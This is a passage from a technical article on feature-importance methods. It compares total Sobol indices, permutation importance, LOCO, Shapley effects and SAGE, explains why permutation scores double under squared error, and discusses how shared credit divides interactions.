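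In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) also argue that forcing scores to sum to the total may distort them when variables interact. They propose a much weaker requirement: a feature should score zero exactly when it provides no information about the outcome beyond what the others provide. Main-effect scores fail this requirement because they give x1 a zero even though it provides such information. Full and shared credit both pass in the present setting, so the requirement gives no reason to prefer either. With independent features and the best possible predictions, a shared score is zero only if every interaction term of the feature is zero. The failures of Shapley values they demonstrate come from correlated features.

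The percentages can be misread. Knowing x1 alone explains none of the variance in the output, and removing x1 loses half of it, but a report that attributes 25 per cent of the variance to x1 suggests that knowing x1 would explain a quarter. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) points out more generally that no description that adds up one function per feature can capture the variance in the interaction terms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds the same weakness in local scores, even when the features are independent. For a product of d features, each with mean zero, every feature receives 1/d of the prediction whatever its value.

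The best defense of additive scores is to present them as an approximation, without claiming that importance is additive by nature. Covert and colleagues do this, and say that predictive power is non-additive for most prediction problems. One number per feature can only approximate the value function, and the Shapley value gives the best fit across all subsets under a particular weighting that they admit is not intuitive. In the running example, the sum of the shares equals v(S) for every set that contains both x1 and x2 or neither, and misses by 0.5 for the other half of all sets. The sum of the full-credit scores, minus 1, is exact except for sets that contain neither x1 nor x2, where it misses by 1. The sum of the main-effect scores misses by 1 when both are present.

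Full-credit scores are accurate when the model includes nearly all the features, main-effect scores are accurate when it includes very few, and shares spread a smaller error over a wider range of subsets. Covert and colleagues conclude that methods which consider all subsets supersede the others. That follows only if the user cares about all subsets, an assumption Verdinelli and Wasserman reject.

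The critics also have a good answer to the charge of double counting. The loss without x1 and the loss without x2 are answers to separate questions, so the same product can correctly count toward both. Adding the two losses and reading the sum as a total is a mistake, but the sum is meaningful as a bound on the loss from removing a group.

The two rules suit different tasks, so neither side refutes the other. Dividing a fixed amount requires shares that sum to it exactly. For removing, screening and auditing, an exact sum doesn't help, and enforcing one hides the quantity the user wants. A report for both kinds of reader can print both kinds of score in separate, labeled columns. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) recommends a different pair, a main-effect score and a total score for every feature, because the difference between them is zero exactly when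 the feature has no interactions.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| How much worse are predictions without this one feature? | Full credit, loss form |
| How much can removing this group cost at most? | Sum of the group's full-credit scores |
| Which features can I fix or drop? | Full credit, from the lowest score up, within a limit on the running sum |
| Does the output depend on a protected attribute? | Full credit, variance form |
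| How much accuracy comes from a leaked column? | Full credit, loss form |
| What percentage of the explained variance should a report give each feature? | Shared credit |
| Which single input should I measure more precisely first? | Main-effect score |
| Does this feature interact with others? | Full credit minus main-effect score |
| Which small set of features is best? | None: compare the values of whole sets |

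## Computing scores that give every participant full credit

Three common methods compute full-credit scores. The total Sobol index measures how much the output changes when one input takes a new random value. Permutation importance shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the prediction error rises. Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, retrains the model without one feature. When features are independent, all three methods give each participant full credit for every interaction, but permutation scores are twice as large as the others, which can mislead anyone who checks their sum.

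### The total Sobol index

The unnormalised total Sobol index of feature i, written T_i below, is its full-credit score in the variance form. Computing it literally would take a loop inside a loop, with many values of x_i for each of many settings of the other features. Mazo and Tournier (2024), in *An inference method for global sensitivity analysis*, use a formula by Jansen that needs only one new value per setting:

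T_i = ½ · mean of (f(X) − f(X with a new x_i))².

The factor ½ is there because the mean squared change is twice the full-credit score, as with a feature frozen at a random value.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw N random inputs as the rows of a matrix A, and N more as the rows of a matrix B.
2. For each feature i, make a copy of A and replace its column i with column i of B.
3. Run the model on A and on the d copies, which takes N(d + 1) runs.
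4. For each i, average the squared differences between the outputs for A and for copy i, and halve the result. Dividing by the output variance gives the normalised index.

In the house-price model, drawing a new location at random leaves it unchanged half the time. Otherwise the price changes by 150,000 for a big house and by 50,000 for a small one. Measured in thousands, the squares of these changes are 22,500 and 2,500, which average 12,500. Including the draws that change nothing halves the mean to 6,250, and multiplying by the factor ½ gives 3,125, the full-credit score of location found earlier.

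The estimate is an average over independent rows, so we can compute its standard error from the spread of the individual terms. In the running example, f(x) = x1·x2 + x3, a new x1 either leaves the output unchanged or shifts it by 2, so each row contributes 0 or 2. The average is 1, and with 1,000 rows the standard error is about 0.03.

The formula also works for groups of features. Replacing several columns at once gives the loss of variance from removing all of them, and replacing every column gives the variance of the output. Mazo and Tournier run the calculation for every subset of inputs, then add and subtract the results to get all the interaction terms and the Shapley effects. One of their applications is a model of cell fate whose 12 inputs have 4,096 subsets; 30 inputs would have about a billion.

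None of these steps uses the true outcomes. An analyst with a fitted model and a table of data can shuffle column i instead of drawing new values. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) points out that this gives the fitted model's total index when the features are independent. The result describes how the model behaves, even where its predictions are wrong.

### Which estimator is most accurate

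Several other formulas converge to the same value as Jansen's but differ in their sampling error. In *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022) tested eight of them on randomly generated functions. Earlier comparisons often used a few standard test functions, so which formula performed best might have depended on that choice. Puy and colleagues varied the function, the number of inputs (3 to 100), the number of model runs (10 to 1,000), the input distributions and the sampling method all at once.

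Four estimators ranked the inputs well: Jansen's, Janon and Monod's, Razavi and Gupta's, and Azzini and Rosati's. The median correlation between their rankings and the true ones was about 0.9. Three others reached only about 0.35, and the last about 0.2. The same leading estimators, except Razavi and Gupta's, were also best at estimating the values of the indices. Razavi and Gupta's overestimates every index at computationally practical settings, but this does little harm to the ranking because the errors are all in the same direction.

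The formulas suggest why some of the older estimators fail. Homma and Saltelli's formula subtracts an average product of outputs from an average square. For an unimportant input, the two are nearly equal, and sampling error can make the difference negative. Puy and colleagues found that the weak estimators often returned indices below 0, and that some also returned indices above 1. Jansen's formula averages squares, so it can't go below 0. Simple algebra turns the numerator of Janon and Monod's formula into Jansen's, which explains why the two perform so similarly.

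Ranking inputs takes fewer runs than estimating their scores accurately. Jansen's estimator ranked inputs well with 2 to 20 runs per input and almost perfectly from about 40 to 60, or about 800 to 1,200 runs for 20 inputs. Puy and colleagues had no exact answers for their random functions, so they used Jansen's formula with a larger sample as the reference. This might favour Jansen's estimator slightly, but hardly enough to explain a gap between 0.9 and 0.35.

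Machine-learning researchers also use the estimator. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, cover the regions of an image with random masks and compute each region's total index for a classifier's output. The explanation is local because it concerns a single image, but the calculation is the same. The inputs are independent because the masks are independent by design. In a photograph of a lynx, the method picked out a region that mattered only if an eye was also visible, which a main-effect score would have missed.

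### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests in 2001, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici later extended it to any model. The analyst measures the model's error on a table of data, shuffles the values in column i, and lets the same model predict again. The score is

permutation importance of i = error with column i shuffled − error with the original data.

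A single shuffle adds random noise, so analysts usually repeat it and average the scores. With n rows, d features and m shuffles per feature, the method takes n(1 + m·d) predictions and no retraining.

The scores should be computed on rows that the model did not see in training. Interpretable Machine Learning demonstrates this with 20 features unrelated to the outcome and a boosted-tree model trained on only 50 rows. Several features have clearly positive scores on the training rows, because the model memorised accidental patterns in those rows, but all the scores are close to zero on new rows.

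Shuffling x1 leaves the other columns unchanged but destroys x1's interactions along with its main effect. In the running example, a row with x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 has the product x1·x2 = −1. After shuffling, the row has an x1 from some other row, so the product is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The x1 column still contains the same values, but shuffling breaks their pairing with x2, which the product depends on. Shuffling x2 destroys the product in the same way.

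Christoph Molnar writes in his textbook chapter *Permutation Feature Importance* that the importance of an interaction between two features is included in the scores of both, so the scores sum to more than the total drop in performance. Without interactions, they sum to approximately the total drop. He lists this as a drawback of the method but also as a strength, because users who ask about removing a feature want a score that includes all its interactions. Checking his claim about the sum against a finished list of scores requires knowing which total drop he means.

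### Leave-one-covariate-out

LOCO takes the idea of removal literally. The analyst trains the model once with all features and once without feature i, and compares the errors on new data:

LOCO score of i = error of the model trained without i − error of the full model.

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the R package of the same name, credits the method to Lei and colleagues (2018). In the running example, x1, x2 and x3 each score 1, and x4 scores 0.

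For squared error and the best possible predictions, the LOCO score equals the total index T_i. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that this index has several other equivalent forms, such as the drop in R² (the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains). They remark that common classifications of importance methods would put these forms in different categories, even though they all define the same number.

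A LOCO score compares two training runs, so chance variation in either run affects it. Burk and colleagues advise refitting several times when the learning algorithm is random. The score also describes the training procedure more than any one model. A feature that the current model relies on may score low because the retrained model can use other features instead. For instance, if two features are exact duplicates, neither gets credit under LOCO.

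When computing LOCO for a feature, the analyst also has to delete any columns derived from it. For example, if the data includes the product x1·x2 as a separate column, deleting only x1 leaves the product in place, and LOCO misses the interaction. For permutation importance, the analyst has to shuffle x1 first and then recompute the product.

The methods compare as follows for d features:

| Method | Extra training runs | Predictions | Needs true outcomes |
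|---|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol index (Jansen) | 0 | N(d + 1) | no |
| Permutation importance | 0 | n(1 + m·d) | yes |
| LOCO | d | n(d + 1) | yes |

If a model with 50 features takes an hour to train, LOCO takes about 50 hours, and longer with repeated refits. The other two methods need only predictions from the trained model.

### Why permutation scores are twice as large

Shuffling x_i damages the model's predictions both by withholding the true value of x_i and by supplying a false one, which the model uses as if it were true. Removing the feature only withholds the true value.

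For squared error and independent features, the two kinds of damage add up exactly. Let F be the model's prediction averaged over x_i, which is its prediction without the feature. The shuffled model's prediction equals F plus a deviation caused by the false value of x_i. This deviation averages to zero and has nothing to do with the true outcome, so

error after shuffling = error of F + mean square of the deviation.

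The mean square of the deviation is T_i, because a shuffled column has the same distribution as the original one. Subtracting the error of the intact model from both sides gives

permutation importance of i = full credit in the loss form + full credit in the variance form.

If the model is correct, the two terms on the right are equal and permutation importance is 2·T_i. *MDA for random forests* (2021) supports this. It splits permutation importance, which random-forest users call mean decrease in accuracy (MDA), into an unnormalised total Sobol index, a second total index computed as if x_i were independent of the other features, and a remainder. When the features are independent, the remainder is zero and the two indices are equal.

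A permutation score therefore has to go with a total that contains both kinds of damage, namely the rise in error when the analyst shuffles all columns independently of each other. For a correct model this is twice the variance of the output. In the running example:

| Feature | Total Sobol index, unnormalised | Permutation importance | LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
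| x3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Matching total | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Shuffling every feature makes the predictions unrelated to the outcomes and raises the expected squared error from 1 to 5, which is worse than the error of 3 from always predicting the mean. The increase of 4 is the total for the permutation scores, and the explained variance of 2 is the total for the other two columns. In all three columns, the sum of the scores divided by the total is 1.5, the mean dimension of the model.

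Comparing the permutation sum of 6 with the explained variance of 2 gives a ratio of 3, which suggests far more interaction than the model has. The comparison is even more misleading for the model x1 + x3, which has no interactions. Its permutation scores are 2 and 2 and its explained variance is 2, so the sum of 4 looks like double counting.

The doubling is visible in the output that Burk and colleagues print for their package. They simulate an outcome of 2·x1 + x3 plus a little noise, train a boosted-tree model and measure performance by R². Shuffling x1 lowers R² by 1.62, and shuffling x3 lowers it by 0.38. A drop of 1.62 cannot be a share of the explained variance, since R² is at most 1. If the features have variance 1, x1 accounts for about 79 per cent of the outcome's variance and x3 for about 20 per cent. Doubling these shares gives 1.59 and 0.40, close to the printed scores. (x1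 has a correlated neighbour, x2, in this simulation, but the model hardly uses it.)

Averaging predictions before computing the error reduces the factor of two. If the analyst predicts each row with m different shuffled values of x_i and averages those m predictions, the error from false values shrinks to T_i/m. For a correct model, the score becomes (1 + 1/m)·T_i, or 1.1·T_i with ten values. Averaging the scores from repeated shuffles leaves the factor unchanged, because every repetition has the same expected score.

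Halving a permutation score is safe only if the model is nearly correct. In the flawed model x1·x2 + x3 + x4, the irrelevant x4 scores 1 in the variance form and −1 in the loss form, which add up to a permutation importance of 0. Molnar's chapter describes the same pattern in overfitted models, where a feature that the model uses without any benefit has a permutation importance of about zero, but its variance-based score can be high. An analyst can separate the two terms with a single shuffle and no retraining by recording the mean squared change in the predictions as well as the rise in error. Half the mean squared change is the variance form, and subtracting that half from the rise in error gives the loss form.

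All of this depends on using squared error. Suppose the outcome is x1 + x3 plus normal noise with variance 1, and the analyst uses absolute error. Each feature scores about 0.61, so the scores sum to 1.22, but shuffling both columns raises the error by 1.01. The sum is a fifth too high even though the model has no interactions, because absolute error does not split into separate parts the way squared error does.

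Some programs report the ratio of the two errors instead of the difference. In Molnar's penguin example, shuffling body mass multiplies the error of a sex classifier by 15.4, so body mass scores 15.4. These ratios cannot be added, because a feature that does nothing scores 1 and twenty such features would sum to 20.

### Is the equal ranking unfair?

The slides for Interpretable Machine Learning, a course at LMU Munich, use the running example to criticize permutation importance. Their plot, which uses absolute error, shows x1, x2 and x3 as equally important and x4 as irrelevant. According to the slides, equal scores do not attribute the performance fairly, because x3 alone contributes as much to the prediction as x1 and x2 together.

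The equal ranking correctly compares how much performance the model would lose if any one feature were removed, though it is wrong as a division of the performance, because x3 deserves twice the share of x1 or x2. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are readings from three sensors in a factory, and the owner wants to know which failure would do the most harm. Any single failure would do the same harm, so a ranking that put x3 first would wrongly suggest guarding it more carefully than the others.

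The factor of two also has a practical meaning in the sensor example. If a broken sensor goes unnoticed and keeps sending plausible but random readings, the squared error rises by 2, as in permutation importance. If the operators notice and switch to a model trained without that sensor, the error rises by 1, as in LOCO.

### Software

The R package xplainfi computes permutation importance, LOCO, variants for correlated features, and a Shapley-based score. It doesn't compute Sobol indices, but Jansen's estimator for them takes only a few lines of code and works with any model that can predict on a table of inputs.

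Users of xplainfi can pass in a trained model to explain, or an untrained learning algorithm, which the package trains on several splits of the data. The second option shows how much the scores vary between training runs. Because the splits share rows, a plain confidence interval is far too narrow. The package offers a correction, for which Burk and colleagues recommend about 15 random splits. The package also accepts groups of features and shuffles or removes each group as a unit. With independent features, a single group containing every feature gives the matching total for the permutation scores.

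Of the seven R packages that Burk and colleagues compare, six offer permutation importance, but only xplainfi and vimp offer LOCO. These two are also the only ones with confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for the scores. vimp trains new models for each set of features and combines several learning algorithms to get close to the best possible prediction, so it suits a user who wants to learn about the data more than about one model.

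In Python, scikit-learn, ELI5 and fippy compute permutation importance for a trained model. The scikit-learn guide *Permutation feature importance* defines the result as the drop in the model's score, so its units depend on the chosen performance measure. With R², a correct model and independent features, the importance scores should sum to twice the model's R² if there are no interactions, and to more if there are. For a model that explains 80 per cent of the variance, the sum without interactions should be 1.6.

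## Computing shares that sum to the total, and deciding how partners split an interaction

The Shapley value divides the total exactly and splits every interaction equally among the features in it. Two global methods use it: Shapley effects divide the variance of the model's output, and SAGE divides the prediction error that the model removes. Sampling makes both practical to compute, and for independent features, two indices that need little computation are often close enough. The equal split is more open to dispute, because some researchers want the partners' shares to reflect how the interaction builds up. This section assumes independent features unless a method is designed for correlated ones.

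### Averaging over orders

Suppose an analyst adds the features one at a time and credits each with the increase in v at the moment it joins. These gains always sum to the total, but each depends on which features joined earlier. The Shapley value of a feature is its average gain over all d! possible orders. In the running example, x4 never adds anything, so the six orders of the other three features are enough:

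| Order | Gain of x1 | Gain of x2 | Gain of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Whichever of x1 and x2 is added second completes the product and receives the full credit of 1. In an interaction among s features, the last one added likewise receives all the credit, and each feature is equally likely to be last, so the Shapley weight is w(s) = 1/s.

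Nobody has to list the orders, because many of them place the same set of features before feature i. Its position is equally likely to be any of the d places, and every set of the right size is equally likely to come before it. Therefore

Shapley value of i = (1/d) · sum over s = 0, …, d − 1 of the average gain from adding i to a set of s other features.

### The axiom that forces equal shares

Four of Shapley's axioms are enough to single out his value:

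- Efficiency: the scores sum to the total.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any set scores zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of other features have the same score.

We can write v as a sum of simple games, one for each set T of features. The game for T is worth m(T) when all members of T are present and zero otherwise. Linearity lets us divide each game's value separately and then add up each feature's shares. The null player axiom gives nothing to features outside T, and efficiency makes the members' shares sum to m(T).

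These three axioms do not determine how credit is divided within T. A rule that always gave x1 90 per cent of the product x1·x2 and x2 the other 10 per cent would satisfy all of them. In the game for T, the value is zero unless every member is present, so the members are interchangeable. Symmetry therefore requires equal shares, which rules out the 90/10 split.

The members are interchangeable only because v depends just on which features are present. Unequal shares require other information, such as what the model predicts when a feature has moved only partway from one value to another.

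### Shapley effects: dividing the variance

Shapley effects, which Owen proposed in 2014, apply the Shapley value to the variance form of v. A sampling algorithm by Goda estimates all d effects together.

1. Draw two independent random inputs, x and y, and a random order of the features.
2. Run the model on x and keep the output, F.
3. Following the order, overwrite one more feature of x with its value from y and run the model again. Compute half the squared difference between the new output and F.
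4. Credit the feature just overwritten with the change in this half-squared difference since the previous step (which starts at zero).
5. Repeat N times and average the credits.

Half the squared difference estimates the variance lost by removing all the features overwritten so far, according to Jansen's formula for groups. The algorithm therefore removes features in random order instead of adding them. An interaction disappears when the first of its members is removed. Each member is equally likely to be removed first, so they again get equal shares.

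Each repetition takes d + 1 model runs, so N repetitions take N(d + 1), the same number as for total Sobol indices. Estimating each effect separately would take 3dN. The credits from one repetition sum to half the squared difference between the outputs for x and y, which averages to the output variance. The estimated shares therefore sum to an unbiased estimate of the total.

However, the same number of runs gives less precision. In the running example, a single credit for x1 has a standard deviation of about 1.9, compared with 1 for a single term in Jansen's estimate of the total index. With 1,000 repetitions, the standard error is about 0.06 on a Shapley effect of 0.5 and 0.03 on a total index of 1. Estimating the Shapley effect with the same relative accuracy as the total index would take about 15 times as many runs. According to Goda, evenly spread sampling points, which can speed up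 the estimation of total indices, are unlikely to help much here because the order of the features is a discrete random choice.

### SAGE: dividing the loss reduction

SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, applies the Shapley value to the loss form of v. Covert and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Average the model's predictions over the data to get the mean prediction.
2. Draw one row of data with its outcome, and a random order of the features. Compute the loss of the mean prediction on this row.
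3. Add the row's features in that order. After each addition, fill in the missing features with values from m sampled rows, average the m predictions, and compute the loss of this average.
4. Credit the feature just added with the drop in loss since the previous step.
5. Repeat for n draws and average the credits.

In a row of the running example with x1 = x2 = x3 = 1 and no noise, y = 2. We start from the mean prediction of 0, which has a squared error of 4, and add the features in the order x1, x3, x2. Adding x1 leaves the prediction at 0, so x1 gets no credit. Adding x3 moves the prediction to 1 and cuts the error to 1, so x3 gets a credit of 3. Adding x2 moves the prediction to 2 and cuts the error to 0, so x2 gets the remaining credit of 1.

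In another row, x2 is −1 and y is 0. The mean prediction is exactly right, so adding x3 makes it worse, and x3 gets −1. Adding x2 then corrects the prediction, so x2 gets 1. Averaged over the two rows, x3 and x2 each get 1, which is their gain in v for this order.

The procedure takes about n·d·m predictions. For images with 784 pixels and 128 sampled rows for filling in, a single draw takes about 100,000. The number of sampled rows, m, should not be too small, because when x4 comes first in the order, the algorithm replaces the exact mean prediction with a noisy average of m predictions and attributes the added error to x4. With fresh rows at every step, this gives the irrelevant x4 an expected score of −0.5/m, or −0.05 with ten rows.

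The variance of the estimates falls in proportion to 1/n, so the program can compute confidence intervals as it runs. Covert and colleagues stop the program when the largest standard error is below a chosen fraction, such as 1 per cent, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

SAGE values equal Shapley effects when the loss is squared error and the model is correct. In the flawed model x1·x2 + x3 + x4, the Shapley effects are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, which sum to the output variance of 3. The SAGE values are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and −1, which sum to 1, the amount by which the model reduces the error.

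SAGE also works for classification. With cross-entropy loss and the best possible classifier, v(S) is the mutual information between the features in S and the outcome. If the outcome is whether two fair coins match, neither coin alone carries any information about it, but together they carry one bit, so SAGE credits each coin with half a bit.

### How well SAGE performed

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE in 2020 on five datasets with 12 to 784 features. In their main test, they retrained models on random feature subsets, using 1,500 subsets for the MNIST images of handwritten digits and 5,000 for each of the other datasets. They correlated the models' performance with the summed scores of the features each model used.

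| Method | Bank marketing | Bike demand | Credit quality | Breast cancer | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.9937 | 0.9815 | 0.9565 | 0.8611 | 0.4868 |
| Permutation importance | 0.9918 | 0.9798 | 0.9571 | 0.8581 | 0.4855 |
| Models with one feature each | 0.9666 | 0.9587 | 0.9542 | 0.8718 | 0.4865 |
| LOCO | 0.9779 | 0.9651 | 0.2621 | −0.0371 | −0.4536 |

SAGE came first on three datasets and second on the other two. But it never beat permutation importance, which gives full credit, by more than 0.003, so the choice between full and shared credit made little difference on these data. The test is also easy for any method with mostly positive scores, because subset sizes varied evenly from small to large, and larger subsets tend to have both higher sums and better models. LOCO failed on the image and gene data because other pixels or genes can stand in for a missing one, which is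 a problem of redundancy rather than interactions.

When Covert and colleagues retrained MNIST models on only the top-ranked pixels, SAGE's rankings gave the highest accuracy. Scores from one-feature models were better for identifying pixels that could be dropped. This fits the earlier point that no single ranking suits every selection task.

They also used SAGE to find corrupted data. In the bank data, they shifted the month by one in one test set and changed the unit of call duration in two others. The model's accuracy fell, and the corrupted feature's SAGE value differed visibly from its value on clean data, which pointed to the cause.

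SAGE values are also the average of local Shapley values computed on the loss of each row. Calculating them that way took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations, because each local explanation had to converge before it was averaged. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that a looser convergence criterion would narrow this gap, though the local explanations would then be too rough to use on their own.

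### Exact values and cheap bounds

An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d sets of features. Plischke, Borgonovo and Rabitti (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis with Shapley Effects*, put the limit at about 15 features, or 32,768 sets, provided that the model takes almost no time to run. Going through every order of the features is much slower. An exact version of the algorithm by Song and colleagues needs d·d! evaluations, which is 36 million for ten features, even though ten features form only 1,024 different sets.

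Plischke and colleagues compute each v(S) once and convert the values into interaction terms in d passes, one per feature. In the pass for feature i, they take each set that contains i and subtract the current number for the same set without i. Their example has three inputs, with v as a percentage of the variance:

| Set S | v(S) | m(S) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 31 | 31 |
| x2 | 44 | 44 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 |
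| x1, x2 | 75 | 0 |
| x1, x3 | 56 | 25 |
| x2, x3 | 44 | 0 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 100 | 0 |

For the pair of x1 and x3, the pass for x1 subtracts 0, the value of x3 alone, and the pass for x3 subtracts 31, the value of x1 alone, leaving 25. Each partner gets half, so the Shapley effects are 43.5 for x1, 44 for x2 and 12.5 for x3. Equal sharing ranks x2 narrowly ahead of x1, while full credit ranks x1 clearly first, with 56 against 44 for x2.

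With independent features and the variance form, an analyst can often skip the exact calculation. The Shapley effect lies between the first-order and total indices, and their midpoint is a tighter upper bound:

first-order index ≤ Shapley effect ≤ ½ · (first-order index + total index).

The proof compares the weights that the three quantities give each term m(T). All three count m({i}) in full. For a larger set T that contains i, the first-order index gives m(T) weight 0 and the Shapley effect gives it weight 1/|T|. The midpoint gives it weight ½, because it averages the first-order index, which omits the term, and the total index, which counts it once. Since |T| ≥ 2, 1/|T| is more than 0 and at most ½. No m(T) is negative, so the first-order index is at most the Shapley effect, which is at most the midpoint. If no interaction involves more than two features, the Shapley effect equals the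 midpoint.

The same comparison gives a better lower bound. If no interaction involves more than k features, every weight 1/|T| is at least 1/k, so the Shapley effect is at least the first-order index plus 1/k of the gap between that index and the total index. An analyst who knows nothing about the interactions can use k = d.

The midpoints equal the Shapley effects if and only if they sum to the output variance. Their sum exceeds the variance by (|T|/2 − 1) · m(T), summed over all sets T with three or more features. In the earlier model 0.71·z1 + z2·z3·z4, all four midpoints are 0.5. They sum to 2, but the variance is 1.5, so the model must contain an interaction of at least three features.

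Running the model on the matrix B as well as on A and its d copies allows both indices to be estimated from N(d + 2) runs. The covariance between the outputs for B and for copy i, which share only the values of feature i, estimates the first-order index. Negative interaction terms can break these bounds, as they can the earlier bounds.

### Faster methods for special cases

For one class of models, functional-ANOVA Gaussian processes, computing exact Shapley values no longer requires a sum over 2^d sets of features. A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random and updates it with the training data. In the functional-ANOVA version, the function is a sum of one part for each set of features, and the parts satisfy the zero-mean and orthogonality conditions of functional ANOVA. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues,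 2025) avoids the sum over sets by using the fact that each part comes from a product of one factor per feature.

A simplified case with three features shows the idea. Suppose every interaction term is a product of the numbers a, b and c that belong to its features. The Shapley value of the first feature is then

a + ab/2 + ac/2 + abc/3 = a · (1 + (b + c)/2 + bc/3).

The bracket depends only on the sum of the other features' numbers, the sum of their pairwise products, and so on up to the product of all of them. Newton's identities give these sums from sums of powers, for example bc = ((b + c)² − (b² + c²))/2, without listing the sets. In the actual model, each number is a matrix with a row and a column for every training point, and the computation grows with the square of the number of features.

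Mohammadi and colleagues report computing times only for the local version of their method. With 22 features, it took 0.62 seconds per explanation, against more than 2,600 seconds for direct enumeration. With 100 features, it took a few seconds. They tested the global version, which divides the variance, on feature selection. On synthetic data with 20 features, it ranked the influential ones higher than first-order Sobol indices and five other methods did. They did not compare it with total Sobol indices, which would have been a harder test because they also include interactions.

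Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, deal with a different problem, the failure of an engineered system with many correlated inputs. The output is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise, and v(S) is the share of its variance that the inputs in S explain. Methods for this problem typically handle fewer than ten inputs. Theirs needs only a sample of inputs that caused failures, plus the known distribution of all inputs. If p is the probability of failure, then

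v(S) = p/(1 − p) · (average density ratio − 1),

where the density ratio compares how common a combination of values of S is among failures with how common it is overall, and the average runs over the failures. Inputs with the same distribution in both groups have a ratio of 1 everywhere and explain nothing. To get the Shapley effects, Monteiro and colleagues average gains over random orders and reuse each v(S) for two successive gains.

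Monteiro and colleagues tested the method on a linear model with 30 correlated inputs, using 5,000 failures and 100 random orders. The most precise of three density estimators took 1 hour and 26 minutes on a desktop computer, and the slowest took over 26 hours. The estimates were mostly close to the reference values. In a model of forest fires with only ten inputs, however, all three estimators agreed but missed the reference values. The researchers suspect that the estimators made similar errors on a complicated distribution, or that the 200 sampled orders were a poor choice. The error bounds would not reveal the first problem, because they measure distance from the method's own average result rather than from the true value. Sampling orders limits how many values v(S) must be estimated, but each estimate still has to be accurate.

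### Half each, or two-thirds and one-third?

The model f = x1²·x2 predicts 1 when x1 = x2 = 1 and 0 at a baseline where both features are 0. Changing either feature alone from its baseline value leaves the prediction at 0, so the whole difference is an interaction, and the Shapley value gives each feature one half.

Integrated Gradients, the local method mentioned earlier, gives a different answer. It moves all features from the baseline to the input along a straight line and tracks the slope of the model. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, write the contribution of feature i as

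(input value − baseline value) · average slope of f in x_i along the line.

At a fraction t of the way, both features equal t. The slope with respect to x1 is 2·x1·x2 = 2t², and the slope with respect to x2 is x1² = t². Averaging these slopes over t from 0 to 1 gives x1 a contribution of 2/3 and x2 a contribution of 1/3. The contributions sum to 1, so this split is as additive as the equal one.

The argument for the path-based split is that a small step in x1 changes the prediction twice as much as an equal step in x2, everywhere along the line. The Shapley value does not reflect this difference because it evaluates the model only at the four combinations of 0 and 1. At those points, x1²·x2 equals x1·x2. It also equals x1¹⁰·x2, for which Integrated Gradients would give x1 a share of 10/11.

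Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, connect the equal split to Integrated Gradients. They cut each feature's move into small steps, treat every step as a separate player, divide the interaction among the steps with the Shapley value, and add up the shares of each feature's steps. With one step per feature, the result is the equal split. With two steps each, x1's share of x1²·x2, averaged over the six ways to interleave the steps, is 7/12, or 0.58. For a smooth model, the shares approach those of Integrated Gradients as the steps get smaller. In the paper's example, x1·x2² + x3, where x1 and x2 swap roles, the shares reach 0.333 for x1 and 0.667 for x2 with 50 steps.

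Belahcen and Mussard call these limiting shares the ground truth and the equal split an irreducible bias. But the convergence only confirms that their algorithm computes the straight-line answer, not that a straight line is the right path. Moving x1 first and then x2 would give the whole interaction to x2, the opposite order would give it all to x1, and the average of these two paths is the equal split.

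The path-based split also depends on how the analyst measures the features. If x1 is the side of a square base and x2 is the height of a box, then x1²·x2 is the volume, and Integrated Gradients gives the side two-thirds of it. If the analyst uses the area of the base instead of the side, the formula becomes area times height, and Integrated Gradients gives each feature half, even though the model and the data have not changed. Shapley values based on presence and absence avoid this problem. Covert and colleagues point out that SAGE values stay the same under any invertible transformation of a feature, such as replacing gene counts with their logarithms.

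Some features have no meaningful values between their two endpoints. For these, Belahcen and Mussard blend the predictions at the endpoints according to the fraction of the distance moved. If both partners in an interaction are such features, the interaction grows as the product of their two fractions, and each partner again gets half. An unequal split therefore makes most sense when features change gradually, in units that the user has a reason to prefer.

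The two splits often rank features in the same order. When Belahcen and Mussard explained how 138 loan applicants with low scores could reach a high one, the rankings of the changed features differed in 17 cases, or 12.3 per cent. The shares of a single interaction can differ more. For one applicant, the interaction between checking account and credit history accounted for 0.132 of the improvement in the score. Equal sharing gave each feature 0.066, while Aumann-SHAP gave 0.114 to the checking account and 0.018 to credit history.

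Aumann-SHAP can give a feature a negative share of a positive interaction. In a heart disease model, cholesterol received −0.0044 of a three-way interaction of 0.0103, where an equal split would have given it 0.0034. Belahcen and Mussard describe the positive equal share as a sign error that could mislead doctors. But the example compares only two patients, and their theorem about smooth models does not apply to this model, which is a set of boosted trees.

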